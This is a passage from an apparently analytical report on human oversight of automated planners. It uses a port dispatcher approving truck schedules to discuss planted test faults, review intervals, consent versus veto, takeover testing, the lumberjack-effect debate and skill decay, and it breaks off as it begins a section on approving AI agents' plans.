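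Planting bad schedules in daily operation avoids some of this, because the dispatcher doesn't know which shift or schedule is a test. Three planted schedules a shift would give 29 in about ten shifts. The system must keep the trucks from ever following a planted schedule, even if she accepts it. It could keep a sound schedule ready for the same cycle, show it to her as soon as she has decided about the planted one, and identify which was planted. This takes part of her 2 minutes, but it also gives her feedback that the job otherwise lacks.

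An experimenter in a simulator can invent a repair crew and a radio call, but faults planted in a working yard have to be based on true facts, because a false report of a closed lane could lead the dispatcher to stop trucks or send people there. It is safer to generate a schedule that ignores a closure already on the planner's map. However, the dispatcher can see the closure on that map, and hiding it from her would be dangerous if she suddenly had to route trucks by hand. Daily planting therefore tests an easier fault than the one that matters most, in which the planner's map is wrong.

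Planting bad schedules may also make her more cautious without making her better at telling good schedules from bad. Suppose that after planting begins, her catch rate rises from 60% to 80%, but her rate of wrong rejections rises from 5% to 10%. She now stops an average of 2.4 of the three real bad schedules in a shift, up from 1.8, but she also wrongly rejects almost 12 more good ones, or about 20 for each additional bad schedule she stops. A port that tracked only the catch rate would count this as a success, however much harm the wrong rejections did.

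She may also start to assume that any bad schedule is a test. If a shift has three real bad schedules and three planted ones, she would be right half the time. If she rejects a schedule that sends trucks through lane 7 but doesn't report that the lane is closed because she thinks the fault was planted, the next schedule may send trucks there again. The rule should be to report every fault as real unless the system has already identified it as planted.

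The port can check whether the planted schedules give a realistic figure by looking for real misses afterward. The repair crews' log shows when each lane closed and reopened, and the planner's records show which schedules used a lane while it was closed. The port can compare the two and count how many of those schedules the dispatcher accepted and rejected, without changing what she sees. This works only for faults that are also recorded somewhere else, but it measures how she handles real faults, which the port can't safely imitate by planting schedules in a working yard.

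## Choosing how often plans come up for approval

A planning program can usually revise a plan much faster than a person can check one, so someone has to decide how often to send the approver a revision. The port chose to send the dispatcher a schedule every 2 minutes, which makes 240 to judge in a shift. With a schedule every 30 seconds, the trucks would respond sooner when a crane fell behind, but the dispatcher would have 960 to judge.

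### The time budget

A designer can start by dividing the time one review takes by the time between plans. If the dispatcher needs 20 seconds for each schedule, her time budget looks like this:

| Time between schedules | Schedules per shift | Share of her time spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 240 | 17% |
| 45 seconds | 640 | 44% |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 67% |

With a schedule every 30 seconds, the dispatcher would be busy two-thirds of the time, and just 2 seconds of radio calls a minute would bring her to 70%. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance could drop significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Their measure of busy time counts active tasks but not monitoring, such as watching a camera.

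Errors can rise well before 100% because 20 seconds is an average. A schedule that looks odd takes longer to check, say 60 seconds if she has to find the right camera. She can finish that check if schedules come every 2 minutes, but if they come every 30 seconds, the planner has replaced the schedule twice by the time she finishes. She therefore has to give up the long checks first, and those are the most likely to catch a bad schedule.

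Other work also arrives in bunches. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy targets. Sometimes a text message removed a target from the mission, and the operator had to make sure that no aircraft fired on it. The twelve people destroyed a total of one wrong target in sessions with 7 unexpected events and seven in sessions with 13, some of which came in groups of two or three within a minute. The busier sessions had about three chances for this error instead of two, which explains only a small part of the increase.

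Overload may also make itself worse. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated an operator who guides a team of vehicles and intervenes more often when results are poor. Once this operator is too busy, each intervention helps less, so results get worse and the operator intervenes even more. In one run, this cycle seemed to set in when the operator was busy about 80% of the time. However, Clare built a decline in the operator's effectiveness above 70% into the model, so the simulation shows how such a cycle could work but doesn't confirm the threshold.

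The port can also use the budget to find its shortest workable interval. If calls and other tasks take 30% of the dispatcher's time and she should stay below 70%, reviews can take up to 40%. A 20-second review needs an interval of at least 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 seconds, and a 40-second review, which might give her time to look at a camera, needs at least 100 seconds. The port should time dispatchers who are checking properly, because someone who accepts schedules unread may take 2 seconds over each and seem to have time for more.

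A shorter interval also gives a bad plan more chances to get through. Until somebody corrects the map, every new schedule may send trucks down lane 7. The dispatcher now sees one such schedule every 2 minutes, but with a 30-second interval she would see four in that time. She would have to reject all of them, because if she accepted the first and rejected the second, the trucks would keep following the first. If she catches 60% of bad schedules and each decision is independent, her chance of rejecting all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. The true figure would be higher, because once she has noticed the closure she will probably remember it 30 seconds later. But it could not exceed 60%, her chance of rejecting the first one.

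### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested the effect of the interval in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. In their simulation, one person supervised three unmanned aircraft and an unmanned boat, which searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The operator identified targets, approved weapon launches, answered messages and could create new search tasks.

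The planner could find a better plan about every 10 seconds, but the experimenters held plans back so that a prompt came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each operator did a ten-minute session at each interval. At each prompt, a sound played and a button turned green. Pressing the button opened a screen comparing the current and proposed plans, and the operator could accept the new plan, reject it or try to change it.

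Rapid replanning could cause high workload and therefore poorer mission performance. Some of the trouble came from the planner itself. Clare (2010) followed up this experiment in a thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, and reported that the planner frustrated about 35% of the participants. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Clare then let operators adjust the planner's priorities, which improved their awareness in some respects but did not significantly change mission performance.

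A port that shortened its interval could suffer more from a slow approver than the MIT team did, because its trucks can't change anything until the dispatcher accepts a new schedule. The MIT vehicles could swap approved tasks among themselves without asking anyone.

### The operators who followed the prompts

Only nine of the 31 people in the first experiment consistently reviewed plans when the planner prompted them. The others ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The nine who complied performed significantly better and had a lower workload, which fits poorly with the concern that approvers are too compliant.

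But these nine people followed the machine's timing more than its plans. Cummings and colleagues report that they disagreed with about 30% of the proposed plans and made their own slightly modified versions. They were busy 44% of the time on average, with no significant difference between the three intervals. According to Cummings, Clare and Hart, people who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative added to their workload. The result supports reviewing plans at regular intervals, but not accepting every plan the machine proposes.

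The study also doesn't show that following the prompts caused the better performance, because the experimenters did not assign people to follow or ignore them. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience, and either difference might have affected how well they did. Someone who is coping well also has more time to answer a prompt, so good performance may have made people more likely to follow the prompts.

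In a later experiment in Clare's 2013 thesis, frequent gamers tended to trust the planner too much. Those whom Clare primed at the start to trust it less performed 10% better than those he primed to trust it more. Even if gamers did well in the first experiment because they worked with the planner, some of them might have done better by trusting it less.

#### How much did human guidance add?

To measure what human judgement contributed, Cummings and colleagues compared the nine with one operator who played a perfectly obedient role, opening every plan when prompted, accepting it unchanged and never creating a search task. This operator completed 27 sessions, nine at each interval.

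| Measure | Nine operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Targets found | More at every interval, by over 20% and up to 50% |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more at 30 and 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The 50% figure is the largest gain on one measure, and it comes from the best performers in the group. Including the other 22 people would probably have lowered it. It also combines the benefits of changing plans and of sending vehicles to search new places, neither of which the port's dispatcher can do. She can reject a schedule, which the obedient operator never did, but the experiment did not test how much the power to reject would add on its own.

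An interval can also affect the machines directly. In the obedient sessions, the vehicles tended to search more ground at longer intervals, probably because they searched when they had no other task, and new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approval. An improvement at a longer interval could therefore come from the vehicles' behaviour, even if the approver judged no better. The port could separate the two effects by first running its planner in simulation at several intervals and accepting every schedule automatically.

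None of these results show how often operators catch bad plans. The MIT team scored targets, area and tracking, and did not plant plans that a competent operator should have refused. The planner prompted the operator when it calculated that a new plan would be an improvement, and the lane 7 schedule would also have passed that test. An operator who followed the prompts could therefore score well overall and still accept a plan like that one. To choose an interval based on how well operators judge plans, the port would have to repeat its trial with planted bad schedules at two or three intervals and compare the catch rates and wrong rejections.

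### Letting the operator set the pace

Because many people had ignored the fixed prompts, the MIT team let operators choose how often prompts appeared. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people each did three 15-minute sessions in the same simulation. The sessions began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but people could change the interval to anything from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off.

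They used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. The intervals they chose depended on where they had started:

| | Started at 30 seconds | Started at 45 seconds | Started at 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who never changed the interval | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Average interval during the session, mean | 65 seconds | 70 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Average interval during the session, median | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 93 seconds |
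| Interval at the end, median | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 69 seconds |

The medians show the effect of the starting value better than the means do, because a few very long intervals raised the means. A port that gives its dispatcher a dial should therefore choose the starting value as carefully as it would choose a fixed one. It should also use the time budget to set a lower limit on the interval, so that she can't choose a pace that leaves no time for proper checks.

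People were least content with 120 seconds. Twenty-one of the 29 changed it, typically to a shorter interval. Clare and colleagues, who had seen the same impatience in the first experiment, suggest that people were bored. Another possible reason is that an operator who created a search task had to open the planning screen to get it assigned to a vehicle, so waiting for the next prompt delayed the operator's own task. The port's dispatcher can't add tasks, so she has less reason to hurry, but she may still get bored. If each review takes 20 seconds, she has 100 seconds before the next schedule and may spend them on something other than the cameras.

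Workload did not differ significantly between the three starting values, whether measured by the share of time people were busy or by their own ratings. In the first experiment, shorter fixed intervals had raised workload. Clare and colleagues conclude that people successfully used the dial to regulate their workload.

Performance still depended on the starting value. People found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45. The area searched did not differ significantly. More frequent reviews probably don't explain the poorer results at 30 seconds, because people could open the planning screen whenever they liked, and the average time between reviews was also much the same whatever the starting value. The extra prompts may have interrupted other work even when people ignored them,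 but the experiment did not test that.

The best pace also depends on what counts as good performance. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier conference paper on the dial, reported that with more replanning the vehicles destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. A port might similarly find that frequent new schedules shorten the queues at the cranes but send trucks back and forth more often. The dial did not improve performance overall, so the argument for it depends on its effect on workload.

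### Consent or exception

If a port's dispatcher can't keep up with approving schedules, the port could give her a veto instead. This would change management by consent into management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person objects. The change would save her time mainly on schedules she stopped checking, because deciding not to veto a schedule takes as long as deciding to accept it.

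Olson and Sarter found that pilots often missed conflicts even when the automation needed their consent. The pilots they asked still generally preferred to give consent, but would forgo it when workload and time pressure were high and the task was not critical. It matters a great deal that the task is not critical, because a person under heavy time pressure will also struggle to use a veto.

The main difference between the two arrangements is what happens to a plan that nobody looks at. Suppose the dispatcher is too busy to look at one schedule in five, and catches 60% of the bad ones among the rest. The three bad schedules and 237 good ones in a shift would then turn out like this on average:

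| | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Bad schedules she rejects or vetoes | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Bad schedules stopped because she never looked | 0.60 | 0 |
| Good schedules held up because she never looked | 47.4 | 0 |

Consent stops 0.6 more bad schedules per shift, but it delays 79 good ones for each extra bad one it stops. The port should accept those delays if a bad schedule could injure somebody, but a veto might be better if a bad one would only waste a few minutes of crane time. The calculation holds only if the previous schedule is safe to keep following, which it isn't if that schedule also uses lane 7.

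Experiments have not settled which arrangement works better. Cummings and Mitchell describe two studies by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised up to four unmanned aircraft. Consent produced the best performance and awareness in the first study but made no difference in the second.

In one group in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. This group scored highest on questions about what current events meant, though the difference between groups was only marginally significant. But the group fired on more wrong targets than people who fired the weapons themselves using a timeline of the mission, with or without the computer's recommendations. Cummings and Mitchell take this as a sign of automation bias.

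The evidence for that reading is weak. Each group had only three people, the difference in wrong targets was not significant, and people who worked from a table of text with no automated help also made more of these errors. But the task resembles the port's problem more than the replanning experiments do. A message arrived by a separate channel and made part of the plan wrong, as the dispatcher might hear about lane 7 by radio, and some people let the plan go ahead anyway.

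#### When to step in

A person who can veto each plan at least has a deadline. In a looser form of management by exception, the person watches the machine or other people work and steps in when something goes wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this role in a proposed form of air traffic control where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions.

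Four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher worked together through a series of imagined incidents. In one, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after it had announced a climb, while rush-hour traffic was approaching. One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would be "a mad scramble". The group considered controlling only the nearest aircraft, but feared that mixing controlled and uncontrolled traffic would make things worse. A general warning would have helped little because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the end, they considered leaving the problem to the pilots.

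Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for controllers deciding when to step in. If they act early, they have little evidence that it is necessary and must restrict many aircraft, because it is not yet clear which ones are in danger. Waiting gives them more information but less time to act, and they must then take much closer control of a few aircraft. Experience may not resolve the dilemma, because although controllers tend to step in earlier after a narrow escape, they then can't tell whether the trouble would have happened without them, and may gradually go back to waiting.

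The group was small, worked from still pictures without a time limit, and did not try the same incidents under management by consent. The study therefore explains how management by exception can fail, but it can't show that management by consent would work better.

At the port, the dilemma is fairly mild for a closed lane. If the dispatcher rejects a schedule on a suspicion, the port usually runs on the previous one for 2 minutes, and she can use that time to look at a camera. The dilemma is much worse for faults that build up, under both consent and exception. When schedule after schedule puts off the same container, she has little reason to object after the third, since the next one may well move it. By the time she has plenty of evidence, the container is already badly late.

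An alarm for late containers would not remove the dilemma. Dekker and Woods argue that designers typically set such alarms to go off too early or too late. They also distinguish detecting a disturbance from judging that whoever is responsible is failing to deal with it. A program can easily detect that a container is 20 minutes late. But to decide whether to step in, the dispatcher needs to know whether the planner will keep postponing the container, which is much harder to detect.

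## Testing whether the approver can take over

A dispatcher who realises in time that the planner is failing still has to do its work. Suppose the planner stops at 11:00. The 12 trucks finish the jobs in the last schedule she accepted, then wait for her to assign new ones. Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task by hand after the automation that was doing it has failed. The dispatcher's catch rate is a poor guide to this, because she can reject a bad schedule without knowing where most of the trucks are.

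### Four steps to measure

The dispatcher has to notice that the planner has stopped, catch up on what is happening in the yard, decide where the trucks should go and send them there. A test that records only the total time can't show which step needs improvement.

| Step | What to time | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | From the failure until she reports it | Whether she noticed unaided, and from what |
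| Rebuild the picture | From her report until she can give each truck's position, load and destination | How many of those 36 facts are right |
| Decide | From then until she has chosen a next job for every truck | Whether the jobs serve the right cranes and use open lanes |
| Act | From her first instruction until the yard moves as many containers as it does under a dispatcher who always routes by hand | Wrong instructions, blocked trucks and idle crane time |

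In practice the steps overlap. For example, she may send truck 4 to a crane before she has found truck 9. To see how dispatchers' knowledge of the yard develops, the port could freeze the simulation at a different moment for each one, such as one, three or five minutes after the failure, and ask for the 36 facts.

The time to the first instruction is easiest to measure, but scoring on it rewards haste. Someone who sends a truck towards a closed lane after ten seconds would score better than someone who spends a minute checking. The scoring should also allow for a dispatcher who begins by halting every truck. That may be her best move, because although the cranes lose some working time, the situation stops changing while she works out what is happening. Pilots can't halt everything in this way, so a takeover slow enough to be fatal in an aircraft may only lose the port money.

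The test result also depends on how the planner fails. If it shuts down with an alarm, the alarm alerts her. If it freezes and leaves the 10:58 schedule on the screen, she may wait several minutes for a new one before she suspects a failure. If technicians warn her at 10:45 that they will switch it off at 11:00, she can prepare. A port that tests only the planned shutdown will overestimate how well she handles unexpected failures.

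Only the first failure in a trial surprises a dispatcher. After that, the dispatcher expects another and watches for it, so each person provides only one fully realistic test of a takeover. If a port tests 20 dispatchers once each and all of them take over safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Repeated trials help identify which step is slow, but they don't test how a dispatcher responds to an unexpected failure.

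As in the trial with planted schedules, the port also needs a comparison group of dispatchers who have routed the trucks by hand all along and face the same traffic at 11:00.

### Experiments with sudden failures

Most takeover experiments give people a session with working automation, switch it off and score what they do next. Endsley and Kaber did this at each of their ten levels in the box-clearing experiment with thirty students. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that, while the automation worked, people gained most when it carried out actions for them. When it failed, these people recovered worse than those who had still been carrying out actions themselves.

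This result doesn't follow the order of the levels, because the computer carries out actions alone at level 3 but shares that work with the person at level 4. Moving from level 3 to level 4 would therefore raise the level of automation but also have the person carry out some of the actions again. The finding is discouraging for the port, because the planner sends every route to the trucks and the dispatcher never practises the step she would have to take over.

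Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) tested several levels of automation with a simulated remote-controlled robot. Higher levels tended to go with lower workload and slightly better routine performance, but with poorer awareness and poorer recovery after a failure. The trend was weaker for recovery than for awareness.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared three aids for handling faults in a simulated life-support system. One aid diagnosed the fault, another also recommended what to do about it, and the most automated could carry out the repair as well. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, and how much they helped depended on how much they did. People who used the most automated aid had problems returning to manual work. A middle level of automation seems to have worked well here, because people got much of the help without the difficulty afterwards. But complacency and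 automation bias appeared whichever aid people used.

*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* also supports a middle setting. Its 36 participants moved a simulated robotic arm with one program that recommended camera views and another that controlled the arm's path. Automating later stages of the work steadily improved performance and lowered workload while the automation was reliable, but caused severe problems when a program failed. One of the programs that failed was meant to keep the arm away from hazards, so some participants had to notice that this protection was gone.

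Some evidence suggests that keeping the final decision helps a person stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation, and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This result is encouraging for the noticing step but less informative about the other steps. The pilot also had a larger role than the dispatcher, since releasing a weapon is carrying out an action as well as agreeing to it.

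Middle levels of automation therefore helped in some of these experiments, as they had in Endsley and Kiris's car-navigation task. But the middle levels differed from one experiment to the next. In the box task, some had the person and computer generate options together, which hurt performance even when the automation worked.

### Combining 18 experiments

Researchers often call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it as a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine work and lowers workload, but makes performance fall further when the automation fails. They had looked for it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

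The experiments measured different things, from decision accuracy to the time people took to find a fault, and few reported how large their effects were. The meta-analysis therefore used only rankings. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well people did. Two conditions tied if their difference was not statistically significant.

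Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two such rankings agree. Suppose the port tests takeover after four arrangements: the dispatcher routes trucks by hand, routes them with the help of forecasts, approves schedules, or can only veto them. Four arrangements make six pairs. If the more automated member of the pair leads to a worse takeover in five pairs and a better one in the sixth, then

τ = (1 − 5) ÷ 6 = −0.67.

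A tau of −1 would mean that more automation led to a worse takeover in every pair, and +1 that it always led to a better one. Tau does not measure the size of a difference, so if approvers took one second longer than people who routed by hand, and the difference was significant, it would count as much as a ten-minute difference.

Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

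| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

If there were no ties, +0.51 would mean the more automated condition did better in about three out of four pairs, and −0.34 would mean it recovered worse in about two out of three.

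The benefit for routine work is well supported, but the evidence about takeover is much weaker. Of the nine experiments, five had a negative coefficient, three had one at or near zero, and one had a positive coefficient. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only departures in the predicted direction. That is defensible because they made the prediction in advance, but with the more usual two-tailed test, *p* would be about 0.06 for takeover and 0.10 for awareness. A 95% confidence interval for the takeover figure would run from about −0.69 to +0.02. A port should therefore treat the trade-off as likely rather than settled.

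The awareness figure is also hard to interpret because it combines answers to direct questions with errors that the analysts took as signs of lost awareness, such as following wrong advice. An approver who accepted a bad schedule would count as having poor awareness, whatever she knew about the yard.

An average over rankings can also hide the finding that matters to a designer. In the box task, recovery was worse when people no longer carried out actions, yet the takeover coefficient is +0.03, which suggests almost no effect. Tau does not reflect this drop because it measures a steady trend across the ten levels, and the person's part in carrying out actions does not shrink steadily from one level to the next.

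#### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The analysts then looked for a point at which the trade-off became steeper. They used six experiments comparing automation that gathers or analyses information with automation that chooses or carries out actions. In these, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine takes over some or all of the choice of action. They attributed this to the generation effect, in which people who choose actions for themselves keep a better picture of the situation.

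Only two of the six experiments have a takeover result in the published table of coefficients, so the −0.90 is less striking than it would be if it came from all six. The life-support experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch has a coefficient of −0.82, and a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers has −1. Their average is about −0.91, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. The other four experiments contribute to the routine figure but not to this one.

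The life-support experiment also puts the boundary in a different place. With three aids there are three pairs. If the most automated aid led to a worse takeover than each of the others, and those two tied, the version of tau that allows for ties gives

τ = −2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = −0.82,

which is the value in the table. That fits the finding that problems emerged for the aid that could carry out repairs. The aid that only recommended them was already past the proposed boundary, yet it did not have the same cost. This experiment is therefore better evidence that people should keep a part in carrying out actions, as in the box task, than that they should keep a part in choosing them.

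The port's dispatcher is on the side of either boundary where people do worse when they take over, since the planner both chooses the routes and sends them to the trucks. The two experiments behind the −0.90 don't show whether pressing "accept" keeps the dispatcher involved enough to avoid this. The meta-analysis's advice is to keep people involved "at least to some extent" in choosing and carrying out actions if takeover is a serious concern, and a manager could argue that pressing "accept" qualifies. The analysts' explanation counts against that argument, because an approver judges a choice without having generated one.

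The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and its analysts doubted simple rules such as "medium is best". That is hard to reconcile with the life-support experiment, in which the middle aid seems to have done little harm to people's ability to take over. There are too few experiments to tell which reading is right.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

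Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone other than students, so the results may not fully apply to a port that hires experienced dispatchers. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The other three tested air traffic controllers, airline pilots and active-duty military personnel working on a futuristic task. When Jamieson and Skraaning set out the results of these experiments separately, the trade-off largely disappeared.

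However, much of it disappeared for lack of data. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman, had measured return-to-manual performance. Its coefficient is zero, which means only that no difference was statistically significant. The 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable (*p* = 0.14). This is weak evidence for the trade-off, but it was coded as no effect.

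Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, whose critique of levels of automation opened the special issue on the subject. By their account, Kaber agreed that the experiments gave inconsistent results and that researchers should study more realistic work, but he wanted to keep the levels and refine them because they are handy and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts badly is not handy and should not be kept just because it has no replacement. They suspected that the concepts were at fault, in which case finer distinctions would not help.

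They then published a test with professionals, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computerised procedure system gave them no automation in one condition and increasing amounts in three others. In each scenario, a relief valve failed to close. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the study found no effect on workload or on how they handled the fault. The lumberjack effect predicts that with more automation, crews would be less aware and cope worse with the fault.

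#### What had failed?

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the automation had not failed. The valve had stuck, but the procedure system kept working, so crews with more automation also had more help dealing with the fault. In a proper test, the procedure system would have stopped or recommended wrong steps.

Both kinds of trouble matter at the port. If the planner crashes, the dispatcher has to route the trucks herself, which is the case Wickens and colleagues have in mind. A closed lane is more like the stuck valve, because something has gone wrong in the yard while the planner runs as designed. But the crews' procedure system could still guide them through the fault, whereas the planner makes the port's problem worse because its map is outdated.

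In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning used three aviation events to argue against defining failure too narrowly. They also warned that defining it too broadly makes models of human performance less useful. A port can avoid the argument about definitions by testing each case and reporting its results separately.

#### What the crews knew and felt

The rise in awareness contradicts the lumberjack effect most directly, but it depends on an unusual measure. After each scenario, operators rated which of the plant's readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues objected that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Because operators gave them only at the end, the ratings could also fail to reflect confusion that the crew had since resolved.

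The operators' own opinions suggested the opposite. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation of this and three other simulator studies, report that operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty and of their cooperation with the automation both fitted the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. People are poor judges of their own awareness, so it would be inconsistent to trust the ratings too much just because they fit the theory. But if operators find a system harder to work with, its designer should find out why.

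The study also had only eight crews. With so few, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, more than one standard deviation. The study could easily have missed a moderate decline in how crews handled the fault. It also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the first half of the trade-off.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and continued to warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work was lacking. They had argued in the presentation that their methods could not be as insensitive as critics supposed, because they closely resembled those of other experiments in the same laboratory that had found the expected effects.

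Their other studies support them to some extent. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, the participants worked alone and were free not to use the automated procedures, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators. In another, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. An observing expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have fallen out of the loop. After filtering the records, the researchers had 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators were in the loop. Specialists examined the 17, and the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

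The expert's button is worth copying in a port trial because it records when someone who knows the full scenario thinks the dispatcher has lost track of the situation. The experimenter can then compare that moment with the dispatcher's answers and instructions.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency procedure, but they were investigating workload. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the evidence on complex work "remains ambiguous". The lack of a proven effect among experts is not a reason to assume that experts who only approve plans can take over. The nuclear crews also differed from the dispatcher in ways that should have helped them. They worked in teams on one main task, and the automation guided them through procedures they could follow step by step, whereas the dispatcher works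 alone and gets finished schedules from the planner.

### Skills that fade over months

The laboratory experiments test people soon after training, so when someone takes over badly, it is mostly because they failed to keep track of what was happening during the session. The experiments can't show whether someone who has approved schedules for two years will also have lost the skill of routing trucks, as Bainbridge warned.

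In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

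Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while they used automation tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This correlation doesn't show that mind-wandering made them worse, because pilots who find such tasks easy may stay more engaged. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) drew lessons from pilots' experience for partly automated cars, and noted that automation also often introduced distractions that pilots then had to manage.

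If the same holds at the port, then after two years the dispatcher will still know how to send a truck to a crane. She is more likely to have trouble keeping track of 12 trucks and seeing which crane will run out of work next. A refresher course on the controls would then train a skill she still has.

Doctors may lose skill much faster. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in these examinations and in those done before the system arrived.

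| | Examinations without AI | Examinations that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| In the three months before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| In the three months after | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), more than a fifth of its original level. The fall appeared within months among experienced doctors.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. It also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or changed their habits. A doctor used to a system that highlights growths may search the screen less actively on a day without it, and might recover quickly after a reminder. A warning before the takeover could help a great deal if the decline is mostly habit, but it would do little to restore a lost skill.

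The AI in these examinations only drew attention to things on a screen, and the doctor still decided what to do and did it. The system therefore automated analysis but not decisions, which is supposedly safe. If it did cause the decline, then keeping people in charge of decisions does not protect the skills those decisions depend on. A dispatcher whose planner only forecast queues might remain good at scheduling but become poor at forecasting.

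The port can measure skill separately from awareness by starting some takeover tests with a full briefing. The dispatcher gets the position, load and destination of every truck, a correct lane map, and time to study them, and then routes the trucks by hand. If she does well with the briefing and badly without it, her routing skill is sound and she needs a better way to learn the current situation when she takes over. If she does badly both times, she needs practice, whether or not her awareness is also poor.

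She should take this test before she starts approving schedules and repeat it at intervals, perhaps every three months, so that the port can see a decline before it needs her to take over. Each test also gives some practice, so dispatchers who take it often may keep more skill than colleagues who don't. Comparing a dispatcher's score with an earlier one is no use for anyone hired after the planner arrives who has never routed trucks by hand. They could score the same every quarter and still be unable to run the yard, so the port has to base the pass mark on what the yard needs at its busiest.

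## What happens when people approve the plans of AI agents

Like dispatchers who have never routed trucks by hand, software developers may have to decide whether to accept a program that an AI agent wrote in a language they barely know. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit". Most of the evidence on approving agents' work comes from coding, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

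### Plans, permission requests and results

Suppose the port replaces its planner with an AI agent, and the dispatcher asks it to clear the backlog at crane 3 by noon. The port can have her judge the agent's work before, during or after the run.

| When she judges | What she sees | Faults she can find | Faults she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: the plan | A list of steps, such as "move four trucks from crane 1 to crane 3" | A wrong goal, a missing step or a method she knows to be bad | Anything the agent does differently from the plan or decides later |
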